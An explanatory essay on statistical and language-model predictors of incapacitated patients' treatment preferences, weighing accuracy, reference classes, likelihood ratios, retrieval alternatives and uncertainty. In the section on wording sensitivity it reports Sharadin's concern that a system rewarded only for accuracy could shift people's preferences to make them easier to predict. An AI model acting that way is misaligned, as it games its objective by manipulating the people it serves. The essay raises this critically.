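As with surrogates, the baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most popular answer. The abstract doesn't give the share of participants who wanted CPR, but it was 65.2 per cent in Meier and colleagues' sample from the same Swiss survey. If the share was the same among the 1,811, always answering "yes" would beat the partners' predictions, and the best model would beat it by 5.4 percentage points, or about 98 more correct predictions.

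This assumes that 70.6 per cent is plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right. The abstract calls it "accuracy", which normally has that meaning. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of accepters and the share of refusers predicted correctly. Always predicting "yes" gets a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, however many people want CPR, so a balanced accuracy of 70.6 per cent would be more impressive.

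Two invented programs show how much the difference matters. Each makes predictions for 1,000 people, of whom 652 want CPR and 348 don't.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepters predicted correctly | 587 | 460 |
| Refusers predicted correctly | 119 | 246 |
| Plain accuracy | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.1% | 70.6% |
| Accepters wrongly predicted to refuse | 65 | 192 |
| Refusers wrongly predicted to accept | 229 | 102 |

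Program B correctly identifies twice as many of the people who would refuse CPR as Program A does, but it also wrongly predicts refusal for nearly three times as many people who want it. A prediction of refusal from Program B has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which raises the probability of refusal from 35 to 56 per cent. Program A predicts refusal less often, but its ratio is about 3.4, which raises the probability to 65 per cent. Both probabilities are far below the certainty that the American courts required before allowing treatment to be stopped.

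Ahmad proposes that developers penalise a false prediction of refusal more heavily during training because, as the majority argued in *Cruzan*, only a false prediction of acceptance can be corrected later. If a false refusal counts as three times as bad as a false acceptance, the program should predict refusal only when its probability exceeds 75 per cent. Ahmad's argument is more convincing for a ventilator, which doctors can withdraw later, than for CPR, which is over before anybody can review the decision, although a patient who survives it can refuse further treatment.

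### Why demographics did so well

According to Code & Cure, demographic features were the strongest predictors in the Swiss study, ahead of clinical history and personal values. The presenters found this startling and wondered what it meant for free will.

Another possible explanation is that the questions about values were too general. Some were about how important it was to people not to be a burden or not to die alone. People who would refuse treatment and people who would accept it may give much the same answers, as with Mary O'Connor's remarks about being a burden. A question about surviving with brain damage might have predicted their choices much better. The personalised model also scored higher than the simple one, so the extra information seems to have helped, even if no single item contributed as much as age or sex.

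A better set of questions might still not produce a useful tool. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) point out that no hospital had adopted a patient preference predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal. They blame a "substitutive design fallacy", meaning that predictors are designed to replace advance directives and to produce a few general preferences regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved. Timing is a problem with CPR, for example, because staff have to start within moments of a cardiac arrest. They would need the prediction beforehand, when many patients could still answer the question themselves.

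### The objection from naked statistical evidence

Critics also object to treating a patient according to what similar people want, even when the prediction is accurate. Sharadin (2018) compares the PPP with *naked statistical evidence*, a term lawyers use for evidence that consists only of a statistic about a group. His argument can be put in five steps:

1. A blue bus runs over and kills a man, and nobody can identify the operator. The Blue Bus Company owns 99 per cent of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court should not hold it liable on that figure alone, although 99 per cent far exceeds the ordinary civil standard.
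2. The figure reflects the size of the company's fleet and ignores how the company behaved. It may have trained its drivers better than its rivals did, and relying on the figure alone denies it the chance to be better than average.
3. A PPP's prediction about S likewise reflects how people with her characteristics answered a survey, and ignores what she herself thought.
4. People form and revise their preferences for reasons. To treat S's preference as settled by her age and background disregards her ability to do so.
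5. Relying on the prediction alone therefore fails to respect her autonomy, even if it is probably right.

Defenders of the PPP reply to the fourth step that prediction doesn't require determinism. Being born in the American Midwest might predict that someone would refuse aggressive treatment without causing the refusal, perhaps because more people there dislike burdening others. It also wouldn't force anyone born there to refuse. This seems right, and a model that gives S a 70 per cent chance of refusing already allows a 30 per cent chance that she wouldn't.

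They also argue that a PPP need not be used alone. Its features can include individual evidence, and the family can reject its prediction because of something they know about the patient. On this view, Sharadin's argument counts only against a rule that makes doctors follow the prediction even if the family objects. For a patient with no family and no records, there may be no individual evidence to ignore, and defenders think a PPP would be most useful and least objectionable in such cases.

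Defenders also reply that a court has reason to be strict about proof because it presumes that the defendant is not liable. A PPP, they say, is for cases in which medicine favours no option, so there is no such presumption to overcome. They accept that CPR is an exception because it is the default in hospitals. This weakens their reply, since the Swiss models predict preferences about CPR. The cases of Nancy Cruzan and Robert Wendland also involved a presumption in favour of tube feeding.

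### Surrogates generalise too

A husband who says "nobody her age would want to live like this" is relying on a claim about a group, probably one he has never checked. If he assumes his wife would want what he would want, he is generalising from a sample of one. Even evidence about a particular person depends on generalisations, as the likelihood ratio for S's remark did. Chief Judge Wachtler rejected much of the evidence about O'Connor because of what he thought older people in general say.

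So the objection can't be to group statistics as such, or it would rule out most of what surrogates and judges do. But S's remarks differ from her birthplace as evidence, because if she had wanted the opposite treatment, she would probably have said something different but would still have been born in the same town. Her remarks can therefore show that she differs from demographically similar people, which a model that uses only her demographic features can't do.

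Such a model therefore makes its mistakes about the same kind of people every time. If 80 per cent of a group would refuse a treatment, the model will predict refusal for the whole group and be wrong about every member who would accept. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is wrong for Americans who would want life-saving treatment even in a coma. Ahmad warns that models trained on whole populations may underrepresent the values of minorities. His example is two patients with the same clinical profile, one guided by personal autonomy and the other by family or religious duty. A model given only that profile would make the same prediction for both, though a relative could easily tell them apart.

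### Evidence the patient would not accept as a reason

John, another critic whom Earp and colleagues cite, objects to using features that the patient wouldn't regard as reasons. His example is Jane, an elderly and observant Catholic who might consider her faith, but not her age, a reason to choose a treatment. If a PPP uses both, her treatment is based partly on something she would reject.

Defenders answer that the program treats a patient's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for wanting it. They imagine Tilquin, an unconscious patient who was not proud of her birthplace and didn't want anyone to consider it when deciding for her. A prediction that uses her birthplace has a 75 per cent chance of matching her preference, while one that leaves it out has a 55 per cent chance. They think using it would better respect her autonomy, because her life would be more likely to go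 as she wanted. Using it would still disregard her wish about how the decision should be made, and they accept that such a wish can sometimes matter more.

The example shows what would be lost by excluding the feature, but the conclusion assumes that the treatment is part of how Tilquin's life goes and the method of choosing it is not. Someone who had spent years trying to escape other people's assumptions about her home town might reasonably disagree. If she had said so while she had capacity, her surrogate would have a good reason to exclude her home town from the prediction, even if that made it much less accurate.

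### One patient, two majorities

Every patient belongs to many groups, and the people in those groups may favour different choices. The probability that a patient would make a given choice therefore depends on which group she is counted in, and the statistics alone can't determine which group to use. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

Ms Keller, an invented patient, is a 70-year-old retired Swiss nurse. She is unconscious, and her heart may stop. Most of Meier and colleagues' older Swiss respondents wanted CPR, so a PPP using her age and country would predict that she wants it too. But *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, a national survey, found that 54.6 per cent of these professionals would choose a do-not-resuscitate order for themselves. A PPP using her profession would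 therefore predict that she would refuse CPR.

Dividing the professionals into smaller groups can reverse the prediction again. In the three groups the survey compared, 63.8, 51.5 and 49.4 per cent chose a do-not-resuscitate order. If Ms Keller belonged to the third group, the prediction would narrowly favour CPR.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. For Ms Keller that might be retired Swiss nurses around 70, but neither survey reports on them, and narrower groups contain fewer people. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a finding that 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease. If the finding came from nine men out of ten, the true share could plausibly be from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. If it came from 900 out of 1,000, the plausible range would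 be about 88 to 92 per cent.

With a fitted model, developers don't have to choose a single group, because the model estimates the effect of each feature from everyone who has it. In the simplest version, they assume that being 70 changes a nurse's odds of refusal by the same factor as anyone else's. The model can then predict Ms Keller's choice even if the survey included no nurses her age, but that prediction is reliable only if the assumption holds. The developers still have to decide whether to record her profession.

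Nurses and doctors may refuse CPR more often because they know how seldom it works. In the survey of professionals, 57.2 per cent estimated survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital to within 5 percentage points. Far fewer of Meier and colleagues' respondents had a realistic idea of it, and those who did were more likely to refuse CPR. If knowledge explains the difference, Ms Keller's profession matters mainly as evidence of what she knew. It would then be better to compare her with the professionals if she spent her career in resuscitation, and with the general public if she hardly ever saw a cardiac arrest. Her old colleagues could probably say which was the case.

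## Predicting from the person's own words

Ms Keller may once have written to a friend about the cardiac arrests she attended as a nurse, and about what she would want if her own heart stopped. A PPP based on age, country and profession would not use that letter, but the P4 that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 would, because it learns from material by or about the patient.

They expect a prediction based on the person's own words to be more accurate for people whose views are unusual for their group. They also expect this method to cover situations that no survey asked about, because someone's writing can reveal values that apply to many decisions. As evidence, they cite studies in which language models predicted people's film ratings and survey answers, though they admit that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to life-or-death choices.

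### What the model would learn from

Earp and colleagues describe five versions of the P4, which developers could combine:

1. A model trained on what the person wrote, such as emails and posts, perhaps with treatment decisions from her health records.
2. A model trained on her answers, given with capacity, to questions about hypothetical treatments.
3. A model trained on her choices in a *discrete choice experiment*, which presents a series of trade-offs, such as a longer life with more pain against a shorter one with less. A phone app could present it as a game.
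4. A model that also uses what relatives and friends say she would want.
5. Any of these, but starting from a model trained on surveys or health records from the whole population.

A person can complete the questionnaire or the choice experiment only while she still has capacity. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project in Singapore that uses this approach, with a "patient co-pilot" that guides people through structured scenarios to learn how they weigh longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. The co-pilot could help someone who has just received a serious diagnosis. S never answered such questions, so a P4 for her would depend on her own writing, her records and her family's memories.

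Marchegiani objects that anyone with time to answer questions for a P4 could use that time to write an advance directive. That is a good reason to offer the directive first. But nobody can write instructions for every combination of illness and treatment, and a person's answers about twenty scenarios might support a prediction about one they never considered.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the words before it. During training, software adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the predictions fit a huge collection of text. *Fine-tuning* continues this training on a smaller collection. For a P4, that would be the patient's own material. Each pass through the material is an *epoch*. Earp and colleagues suggest using more epochs for health records than for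 material such as shopping history, so that the records have more influence.

Developers can also leave the parameters unchanged and put the patient's material in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives along with the question. The prompt might contain the transcript of a long interview, followed by a description of her illness and the treatment options.

Suppose Ms Keller once texted a former colleague, "If I ever end up like that, just shoot me." Marchegiani argues that fine-tuning would discard the date, the recipient and the surrounding conversation, so a joke would count as much as a solemn wish. Developers could preserve some of this context by adding a label such as "to a former colleague, June 2019" and including the colleague's replies. With enough examples, the model might learn that Ms Keller joked with colleagues and was serious with her sister. But she may have sent very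 few messages about illness to either of them. There is also no reliable way, after fine-tuning, to trace a prediction back to the messages that influenced it.

A prompt can include the date, the recipient and the surrounding messages, and a reader can check the prediction against the same text. Developers need to test whether the model gives these details sensible weight. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning can recover a tone of voice from text that doesn't convey it, although Earp and colleagues point out that developers can now fine-tune models on sound and video too.

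Prompts have a length limit, and Marchegiani doubts that years of someone's messages would fit. Software could first search the messages and put only the relevant ones in the prompt. Such a system would both retrieve and predict, so the choice between the two is less stark than people in the debate suggest.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. Her argument has five steps:

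1. A P4 has two aims. Its prediction should match what the patient would have chosen, and it should rest on beliefs, values and commitments that she herself expressed. The second aim is what distinguishes it from a PPP.
2. Either the patient's digital material contains evidence of her preference or it doesn't.
3. If it does, her family and doctors could read that evidence directly, with its context. The P4 is then unnecessary, and worse than the original material because fine-tuning removes the context.
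4. If it doesn't, the P4 fills the gap with patterns from the text of other people. It may still be right, but only by luck or because the patient resembles those people, as with a PPP. It is also misleading, because the prediction appears to be based on her own words.
5. So a P4 is always either unnecessary or unhelpful.

She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed for the rest of her life. Alice has no advance directive.

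In one version of the case, the evidence is clear. A month before the crash, Alice had a long, thoughtful exchange of messages with a close friend about a right-to-die case, and wrote that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, severely brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 predicts that she would refuse life support. Marchegiani argues that her family could learn as much from reading the message, and could also see how recent and serious it was.

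In another version, Alice's messages never mention medical treatment, the end of life, religion or related values. The P4 still predicts that she wants to stay on life support, and the answer looks just as authoritative as one based on her own statements.

Marchegiani thinks the most realistic version of Alice's case has conflicting evidence. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a friend that she was having doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to reproduce the view that appears most often. Training for extra epochs on private messages wouldn't help, because Alice expressed both views privately and at about the same time.

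Likelihood ratios show why counting Alice's statements would be a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of people in her position who would now refuse life support still repeat the church's view to their families, as do 95 per cent of those who would accept it, and that 50 per cent of refusers confide doubts like hers to a friend, compared with 10 per cent of accepters. What she told her family then has a likelihood ratio for refusal of about 0.95, however often she said it, and what she told her friend has a ratio of 5. If she was equally likely to refuse or accept before this evidence, the probability that she would refuse is now about 83 per cent.

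Marchegiani is right that a model which follows the most frequent statement would fail Alice, but her example doesn't show that every P4 would fail her. A model given Alice's messages in its prompt, each labelled with its recipient, could take into account that Alice was afraid of her family's reaction. A relative reading the same messages would have to make the same inference, and might be reluctant to make it.

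### Scattered clues

A patient's material can be useful evidence even when it is too weak to settle the question. The dilemma's weak point is its assumption that the material either contains her answer or is useless.

Suppose Alice never wrote about life support, but her messages contain six small clues to whether she would want it. For example, she left a good job because her manager checked all her work, and she refused her sister's help after breaking a leg. Each clue is 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse life support as among people who would accept it. Starting from even odds, a single clue raises the probability of refusal to only 60 per cent, which is too low to base a decision on. If the six clues are independent within each group, together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, and raise the probability to 92 per cent.

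The six clues may not be independent. If they all reflect one trait, a dislike of depending on others, and it is twice as common among refusers, they can't raise the odds above 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent, for the same reason as with the hundred posts about dying naturally. Scattered clues therefore add more when they concern different things, such as her attitude to pain, her plans for her children and her response to an earlier illness. People find it hard to combine many weak, overlapping clues in their heads, so a statistical model might do better than a reader.

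Marchegiani could reply that a model has to learn from other people how a dislike of help relates to refusing life support, so the P4 is a PPP after all. But relatives and judges generalise from other people too, and Alice's refusal of help, unlike her birthplace, would probably have been different if she had been a different sort of person. Her refusal also arguably expresses a value, unlike the Chinese takeaways and horror films in Marchegiani's own example of a useless correlation with refusing life support, so it should count as individual evidence even on Marchegiani's strict definition.

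In an endnote, Marchegiani concedes that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question. She adds that a P4 should be compared with her retriever as well as with human surrogates, and that it would have to be significantly more accurate than the retriever to justify being less transparent.

To test whether scattered clues are useful, researchers could ask volunteers for their treatment choices and permission to use their messages. They would delete every passage about illness, death, disability or religion, then compare a P4 using the remaining text with a PPP using age, sex and similar facts. If the P4 did better, the remaining text would contain information about preferences that no single quotation reveals. If it did no better, Marchegiani's argument would be much stronger.

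### The retriever

Marchegiani's alternative uses *vector search*, which finds passages with similar meanings even if they use different words. She outlines how it would work:

1. Software divides the patient's messages, posts and records into short passages and attaches the date and source to each.
2. An *embedding model* converts every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
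3. A clinician enters a question, such as whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage.
4. A language model rewrites the question as two opposing statements, "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage".
5. The software finds the passages closest in meaning to each statement.
6. A language model arranges them under "for" and "against", word for word, with links to the originals.

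If the search finds nothing relevant, the retriever can return an empty list instead of a confident guess. Marchegiani accepts that the retriever is worse for privacy than a P4, because a search for Alice's views on paralysis might show her husband a message about an affair. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results before he sees them.

Even so, the retriever does some of the interpretation itself. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and an email telling a new colleague that her faith is important to her as evidence for it. Many people who want every treatment are registered donors, and religious people disagree about life support. Both items probably have ratios close to 1, but the family sees each one under a heading that assigns it to one side.

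If the software shows only the five best matches for each statement, a patient who wrote forty messages against life support and five in favour will appear evenly divided. The retriever should at least report how many relevant passages it found on each side and how many separate occasions they came from.

Vector search may also have trouble with step 5, because the two opposing statements differ by only two words and could match many of the same passages. The language model would then have to do most of the sorting. The search would probably miss the scattered clues, since a message about refusing a sister's help isn't close in meaning to a sentence about brain damage. So the retriever should work best when the patient said something explicit, but a P4 is most useful when she didn't, which is also when its errors are hardest to notice.

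### Sensitivity to wording

A prediction about Alice should not depend on how politely the nurse types the question. Sharadin points out in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* that politeness, punctuation and word choice often substantially affect a language model's output. In one study he cites, models were more likely to give inaccurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. Different models also respond best to different wordings, and fine-tuning can change which wordings work.

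This last point is a particular problem for a fine-tuned P4, because every patient would have a different model. Developers might find a wording that works well for a thousand volunteers, but it might not work for Alice, whose model would have been trained on different text. With prompting, every patient shares the same underlying model, so tests on volunteers are a better guide to how a wording will work for her.

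Sharadin also rejects the argument that language models should be able to predict medical preferences because their main function is prediction. Climate models predict things too, he says, but no amount of data would enable them to predict whether someone wants CPR. The comparison is a little unfair, since language models learn from text that includes a great deal about what people want and why, while climate data include nothing of the kind. But he is right that being good at predicting the next word doesn't show that a model can predict people's choices.

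Earp and colleagues agree that wording is an important problem. They propose testing different prompts systematically, training the staff who use them, and using techniques such as *prompt ensembling*, which combines the answers to several versions of a question. They add that the framing of a question also influences people. Research on default options in advance directives supports this point, since a cross already printed on a form changed what many patients chose.

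Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, think human surrogates compare favourably with a P4, because a hospital would stop relying on a relative whose answer about life support changed with the doctor's phrasing. But hospitals may not notice such a relative, since they seldom ask the same question in two ways. They could easily ask a P4 the question in twenty different wordings. If eleven answers favoured treatment and nine opposed it, nobody should treat the majority as the patient's preference. Twenty identical answers would show that the model is consistent but not that it is accurate, since a program that always answers "yes" would also give identical answers.

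Sharadin's moral objection concerns systems that influence the preferences they predict. If developers reward a system only for accuracy, it can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to predict. Video recommendations, for example, might do this by drawing viewers towards one kind of video. A P4 consulted after Alice's crash can't change what she wanted, but the risk applies to tools like the Singapore co-pilot, which work with people still forming their views.

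### Falling back on common views

Starke and Jox also worry that a fine-tuned P4 could fall back on the most common view in its original training text. It might use Alice's favourite expressions while giving an opinion she rejected. Marchegiani makes the same point about patients whose material contains no relevant evidence, but Starke and Jox think it could happen even when a patient's views were the opposite of the common one.

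Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem. The number of training epochs and how many layers developers update both affect how strongly the model reflects the patient's text. Quoting another commentator, Lukas Meier ("let's build them and find out"), they say that only tests can show how well this works.

That is a fair answer for a patient who clearly expressed an unusual view. It doesn't help if she expressed no view, because training for more epochs makes a model reproduce her text more closely without adding anything the text left out. Falling back on a common view isn't always a fault, since a good prediction should stay close to the base rate for similar people when the personal evidence is weak. But the most common view in online writing isn't a base rate for any known group, and it may overrepresent people who like to argue about euthanasia. The version of the P4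 that starts from population surveys would handle this better than the other four.

An overall accuracy score can hide the problem, because a P4 that ignored patients' writing and always predicted the most popular choice could still score well. Researchers could detect this by giving the model one patient's medical situation with another patient's messages. If its predictions hardly changed, the model would be making almost no use of the messages, even if its answers sounded personal.

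*The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the March 2026 study in which four models always acknowledged patients' stated values, also had the models make recommendations for patients who had stated no preferences. The models rated how aggressive each recommendation was on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. So if a patient left little evidence of their preferences, the result may depend on which company's model the hospital uses.

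When patients stated values that pointed towards more or less aggressive treatment, the models' recommendations moved in the expected direction in 62.5 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive to those values. Having it list the patient's values before answering made its recommendations slightly less responsive. Having it score each option against those values raised the number that moved in the expected direction from four out of eight to five.

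The main experiment was small, with 104 trials based on two patients' cases and one run per trial, and newer versions have since replaced the models. It also tested recommendations, and a doctor may reasonably recommend the same drug to a cautious patient and a bold one. A P4 that predicted the same choice for both would be more worrying. Still, the result is a warning about P4s that give reasons. Earp and colleagues imagine one citing an email in which a man said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. The email would be worth reading, but citing it wouldn't prove that it had influenced the prediction.

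### What the experiments have measured

Much of the early evidence concerns how well models imitate a person's style. Earp and colleagues cite a model fine-tuned on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett that gave convincingly Dennett-like answers to new questions. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tuned models to imitate five participants. The researchers checked how closely the output resembled each person's real responses and whether it led to similar estimates of their score on a cognitive test. The resemblance was close, but a model might imitate how someone speaks without being able to predict whether they would want a ventilator. The researchers didn't test whether the models could predict the participants' choices.

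Park and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's answers with people's own. They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood to immigration policy, and put the transcripts in the model's prompt. The model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

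The main result, about 85 per cent, is the model's accuracy relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers, but both sides of the P4 debate have cited it as if it were the share of answers the model got right. Marchegiani gives 84 per cent and argues that a fine-tuned P4 would probably do worse, because it wouldn't be given the transcript when answering. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85 per cent accuracy on treatment choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. Elsewhere in the same paper they explain that the figure is relative, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) describes it the same way.

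Accuracy relative to a human benchmark can be much higher than raw accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* also reports results for Twin-2K-500, a 2025 data set with more than 500 answers from each person. Models given these answers predicted the same people's other answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy, about 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark, which implies that people repeated about 82 per cent of their own answers. If Park's participants were equally consistent, a relative score of 85 per cent would mean that the model matched about 70 per cent of their answers. Surrogates average 68 per cent on treatment questions, but the two figures come from different questions with different base rates, so they don't show whether models or surrogates predict treatment choices better.

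The Twin-2K-500 models also reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for. These effects are typically differences in how people respond when an experimenter changes something about the situation. A predictor could therefore predict a person's general attitudes well and still fail to predict how her choice would change if, for example, her chance of recovery fell from 30 per cent to 5 per cent.

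None of these researchers tried to predict choices about medical treatment. Starke and colleagues did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, but their Swiss predictor used survey answers and no language model.

An early trial comparing a P4 with real surrogates might well be small, and its results could be hard to interpret. Suppose researchers recruit 20 patients, each with a surrogate, and ask about five treatment choices per patient. In this invented example, the P4 predicts 80 of the 100 choices correctly, surrogates alone predict 60, and surrogates who have seen the P4's prediction get 65 right.

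A lead of 20 choices out of 100 would be promising, but even if all 100 were independent, the P4's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent. Five choices by one patient are not independent, so the range would be wider, and a few unusually predictable patients could account for much of the lead.

The score for assisted surrogates might matter more to hospitals, since Earp and colleagues want families to use a P4 as one source of information among several. On these figures, seeing the prediction helps surrogates get only five more answers right, and the P4 is right on at least 15 choices that the assisted surrogates get wrong. The surrogates might distrust the model or think they know the patient better. Researchers could also give another group of surrogates the patient's own statements without a prediction, which would test Marchegiani's retriever at the same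 time.

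## Representing uncertainty about a preference

Rzepiński and colleagues argue that a P4 needs more than a good record of predictions, and that a decision based on its profile of a patient should "certainly" agree with the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that no surrogate could meet that standard, and perhaps not even the patient could. Their reply seems right, but a system that can't be certain still has to express how uncertain it is, and about what.

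Mr Brandt, a hypothetical 74-year-old patient, is unconscious after a stroke, and his heart may stop. He has no advance directive. His sister remembers that two years ago, after paramedics resuscitated a neighbour, he said, "If my heart stops, leave it alone."

### Five things to be unsure about

His sister's report leaves at least five things uncertain.

| Uncertainty | In Mr Brandt's case | What could reduce it |
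|---|---|---|
| What he said | His sister may have misremembered his words | Another witness, or a message from the time |
| What he meant | He may have been joking, or thinking only of people who are already dying | What prompted the remark, and how he replied to questions |
| Whether the view persisted | He had two years in which to change his mind | Later remarks or choices |
| Whether the model fits him | The percentages come from other people, who may differ from him in ways nobody recorded | Tests on people more like him |
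| Whether there is a fact to find | He might choose differently depending on which version of him the family imagines | A decision about which version they mean |

A system that reported only "low confidence" would leave the patient's sister not knowing what to do next. She could phone the neighbour if the doubt is about what he said, but if it is about whether the model fits him, only researchers could reduce it, and not in time to help him.

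### From 35 per cent to 63 per cent

Suppose that 35 per cent of people like Mr Brandt would refuse CPR, which is close to the share in the Swiss survey of older adults. Suppose also that people who would refuse are four times as likely to make his remark as people who would accept, and that there is an 85 per cent chance that his view persisted. (The last two figures are invented.) The calculation then has three steps:

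1. The odds of refusal start at 35 to 65, or about 0.54.
2. The remark multiplies them by 4. The new odds are about 2.15, which is a probability of 68 per cent.
3. If his view did not persist, the remark is no longer evidence and the probability returns to 35 per cent. The overall probability is 0.85 × 68 + 0.15 × 35, or 63 per cent.

Returning to the base rate is a simplification, because a man who changed his mind may have reversed his view. The simplification makes almost no difference here, since assuming a complete reversal also gives 63 per cent.

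The likelihood ratio of 4 is much less certain. It depends on how accurate his sister's memory is and how likely it is that he was joking, and nobody has measured either. If the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 8, the result varies considerably.

| Likelihood ratio | After the remark | After allowing for a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 49% |
| 4 | 68% | 63% |
| 8 | 81% | 74% |

By comparison, if the chance that his preference persisted were 70 per cent instead of 85, the result would fall by only 5 points. His sister would therefore probably learn more by asking the neighbour about the original conversation than by searching for signs that he later changed his mind.

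The base rate is uncertain too, because Mr Brandt may differ from the people in the survey. If the base rate is between 25 and 45 per cent, and the likelihood ratio between 2 and 8, the result could be anywhere from 38 to 80 per cent. The calculation does not account for the possibility that there is no fact about what he would choose.

### A single probability

The simplest report would be "63 per cent likely to refuse". This combines the first four uncertainties in one figure, which researchers can score and a decision-maker can compare with a threshold.

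The main objection to a single figure is that it hides how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the *balance* of evidence, meaning how far it favours one answer, from its *weight*, meaning how much of it there is. His sister's memory justifies a 63 per cent probability that Mr Brandt would refuse CPR, but a call to the neighbour could lower it to 49 per cent. If the same figure came from a survey of 10,000 people very like him, one more conversation would hardly change it.

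A single figure can also look more exact than it is. A program could print 63.3 per cent for Mr Brandt, although the evidence supports 61 or 66 just as well.

### A distribution over probabilities

A system could instead give a weight to each possible likelihood ratio. If 2, 4 and 8 are equally plausible, it would report probabilities of 49, 63 and 74 per cent, each with a weight of one-third. His sister could then see that the answer depends heavily on what she can find out about the remark.

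Developers have used distributions in other kinds of personalisation. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a method that represents each user's preferences as a distribution and makes less extreme predictions when it has little data on that user's behaviour. In most settings, its probabilities matched users' choices better than those of a standard method that wasn't tailored to individual users. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from personalisation rather than from representing uncertainty.

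A distribution requires more information than anyone has about Mr Brandt. Nobody knows whether the three ratios are equally plausible, and if the weights are uncertain as well, the system seems to need a distribution over distributions. The extra detail may also make no difference when the decision can't wait, because a decision-maker who chooses between two options by their expected outcomes needs only the average, which is 62 per cent.

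### A set of probabilities

Some philosophers would keep the whole set of probabilities that the evidence allows, rather than assign weights that nobody can justify. They call this *imprecise probability*, or imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. When new evidence arrives, every member updates by the usual rule. One member of Mr Brandt's committee uses a likelihood ratio of 2 and ends at 49 per cent, another uses 8 and ends at 74, and the system reports the range.

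A problem Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961 shows why someone might represent uncertainty with a set of probabilities rather than a single one. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red marble than a blue one, but the same people would often rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if red is less probable, so no single probability explains both. A set can explain both because these people prefer known odds, and the chance of red is exactly one third while the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two thirds.

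Families might likewise treat a 50 per cent chance from a large survey differently from a chance that could be anything between 20 and 80 per cent. Even if they did, that wouldn't make it rational. Some experiments have also found Ellsberg's pattern less common than people usually suppose.

### Can a set guide a choice?

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that sets of probabilities can't guide choice properly. He uses two bets, which are adapted here to Mr Brandt's range of 49 to 74 per cent. Imagine a gambler who cares only about money:

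- Bet A loses $35 if Mr Brandt would refuse CPR, and wins $65 if he would accept.
- Bet B wins $45 if he would refuse, and loses $55 if he would accept.

The gambler knows in advance that he will be offered bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. He will learn nothing about Mr Brandt in between. The argument runs as follows:

1. Taking both bets gains $10 whatever Mr Brandt would choose, so a rational gambler will take at least one of them.
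2. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of refusal is below 65 per cent, and bet B if it is above 55 per cent.
3. The gambler's range extends above and below both figures. The most natural rule then makes each bet optional.
4. If each bet is optional, he may decline both and give up a certain $10.
5. So the most natural rule for choosing with a set of probabilities permits an irrational choice.

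The gambler could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint of his range, which is about 62 per cent. But Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability, it would be strange for it to fix the exact odds at which he should bet. Another rule would let him decline either bet but not both. Elga objects that bet B offers the same gains and losses whatever the gambler did about bet A, so his choice about A shouldn't affect whether he takes B.

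Isaac Levi accepted that someone could rationally decline both bets. He thought a person need not use the same probability in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with a set of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

Doctors make a series of decisions about the same patient. Suppose that Mr Brandt's doctors attempt CPR on Monday because the probability that he would refuse could be as low as 49 per cent, then remove his ventilator on Tuesday because it could be as high as 74 per cent. If his prognosis hasn't changed and he would either accept both treatments or refuse both, he would endure CPR and then die anyway, which is worse for him than giving both treatments or withholding both. So Elga's argument is a good reason to use the same probability, or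 at least the same rule, throughout a patient's care.

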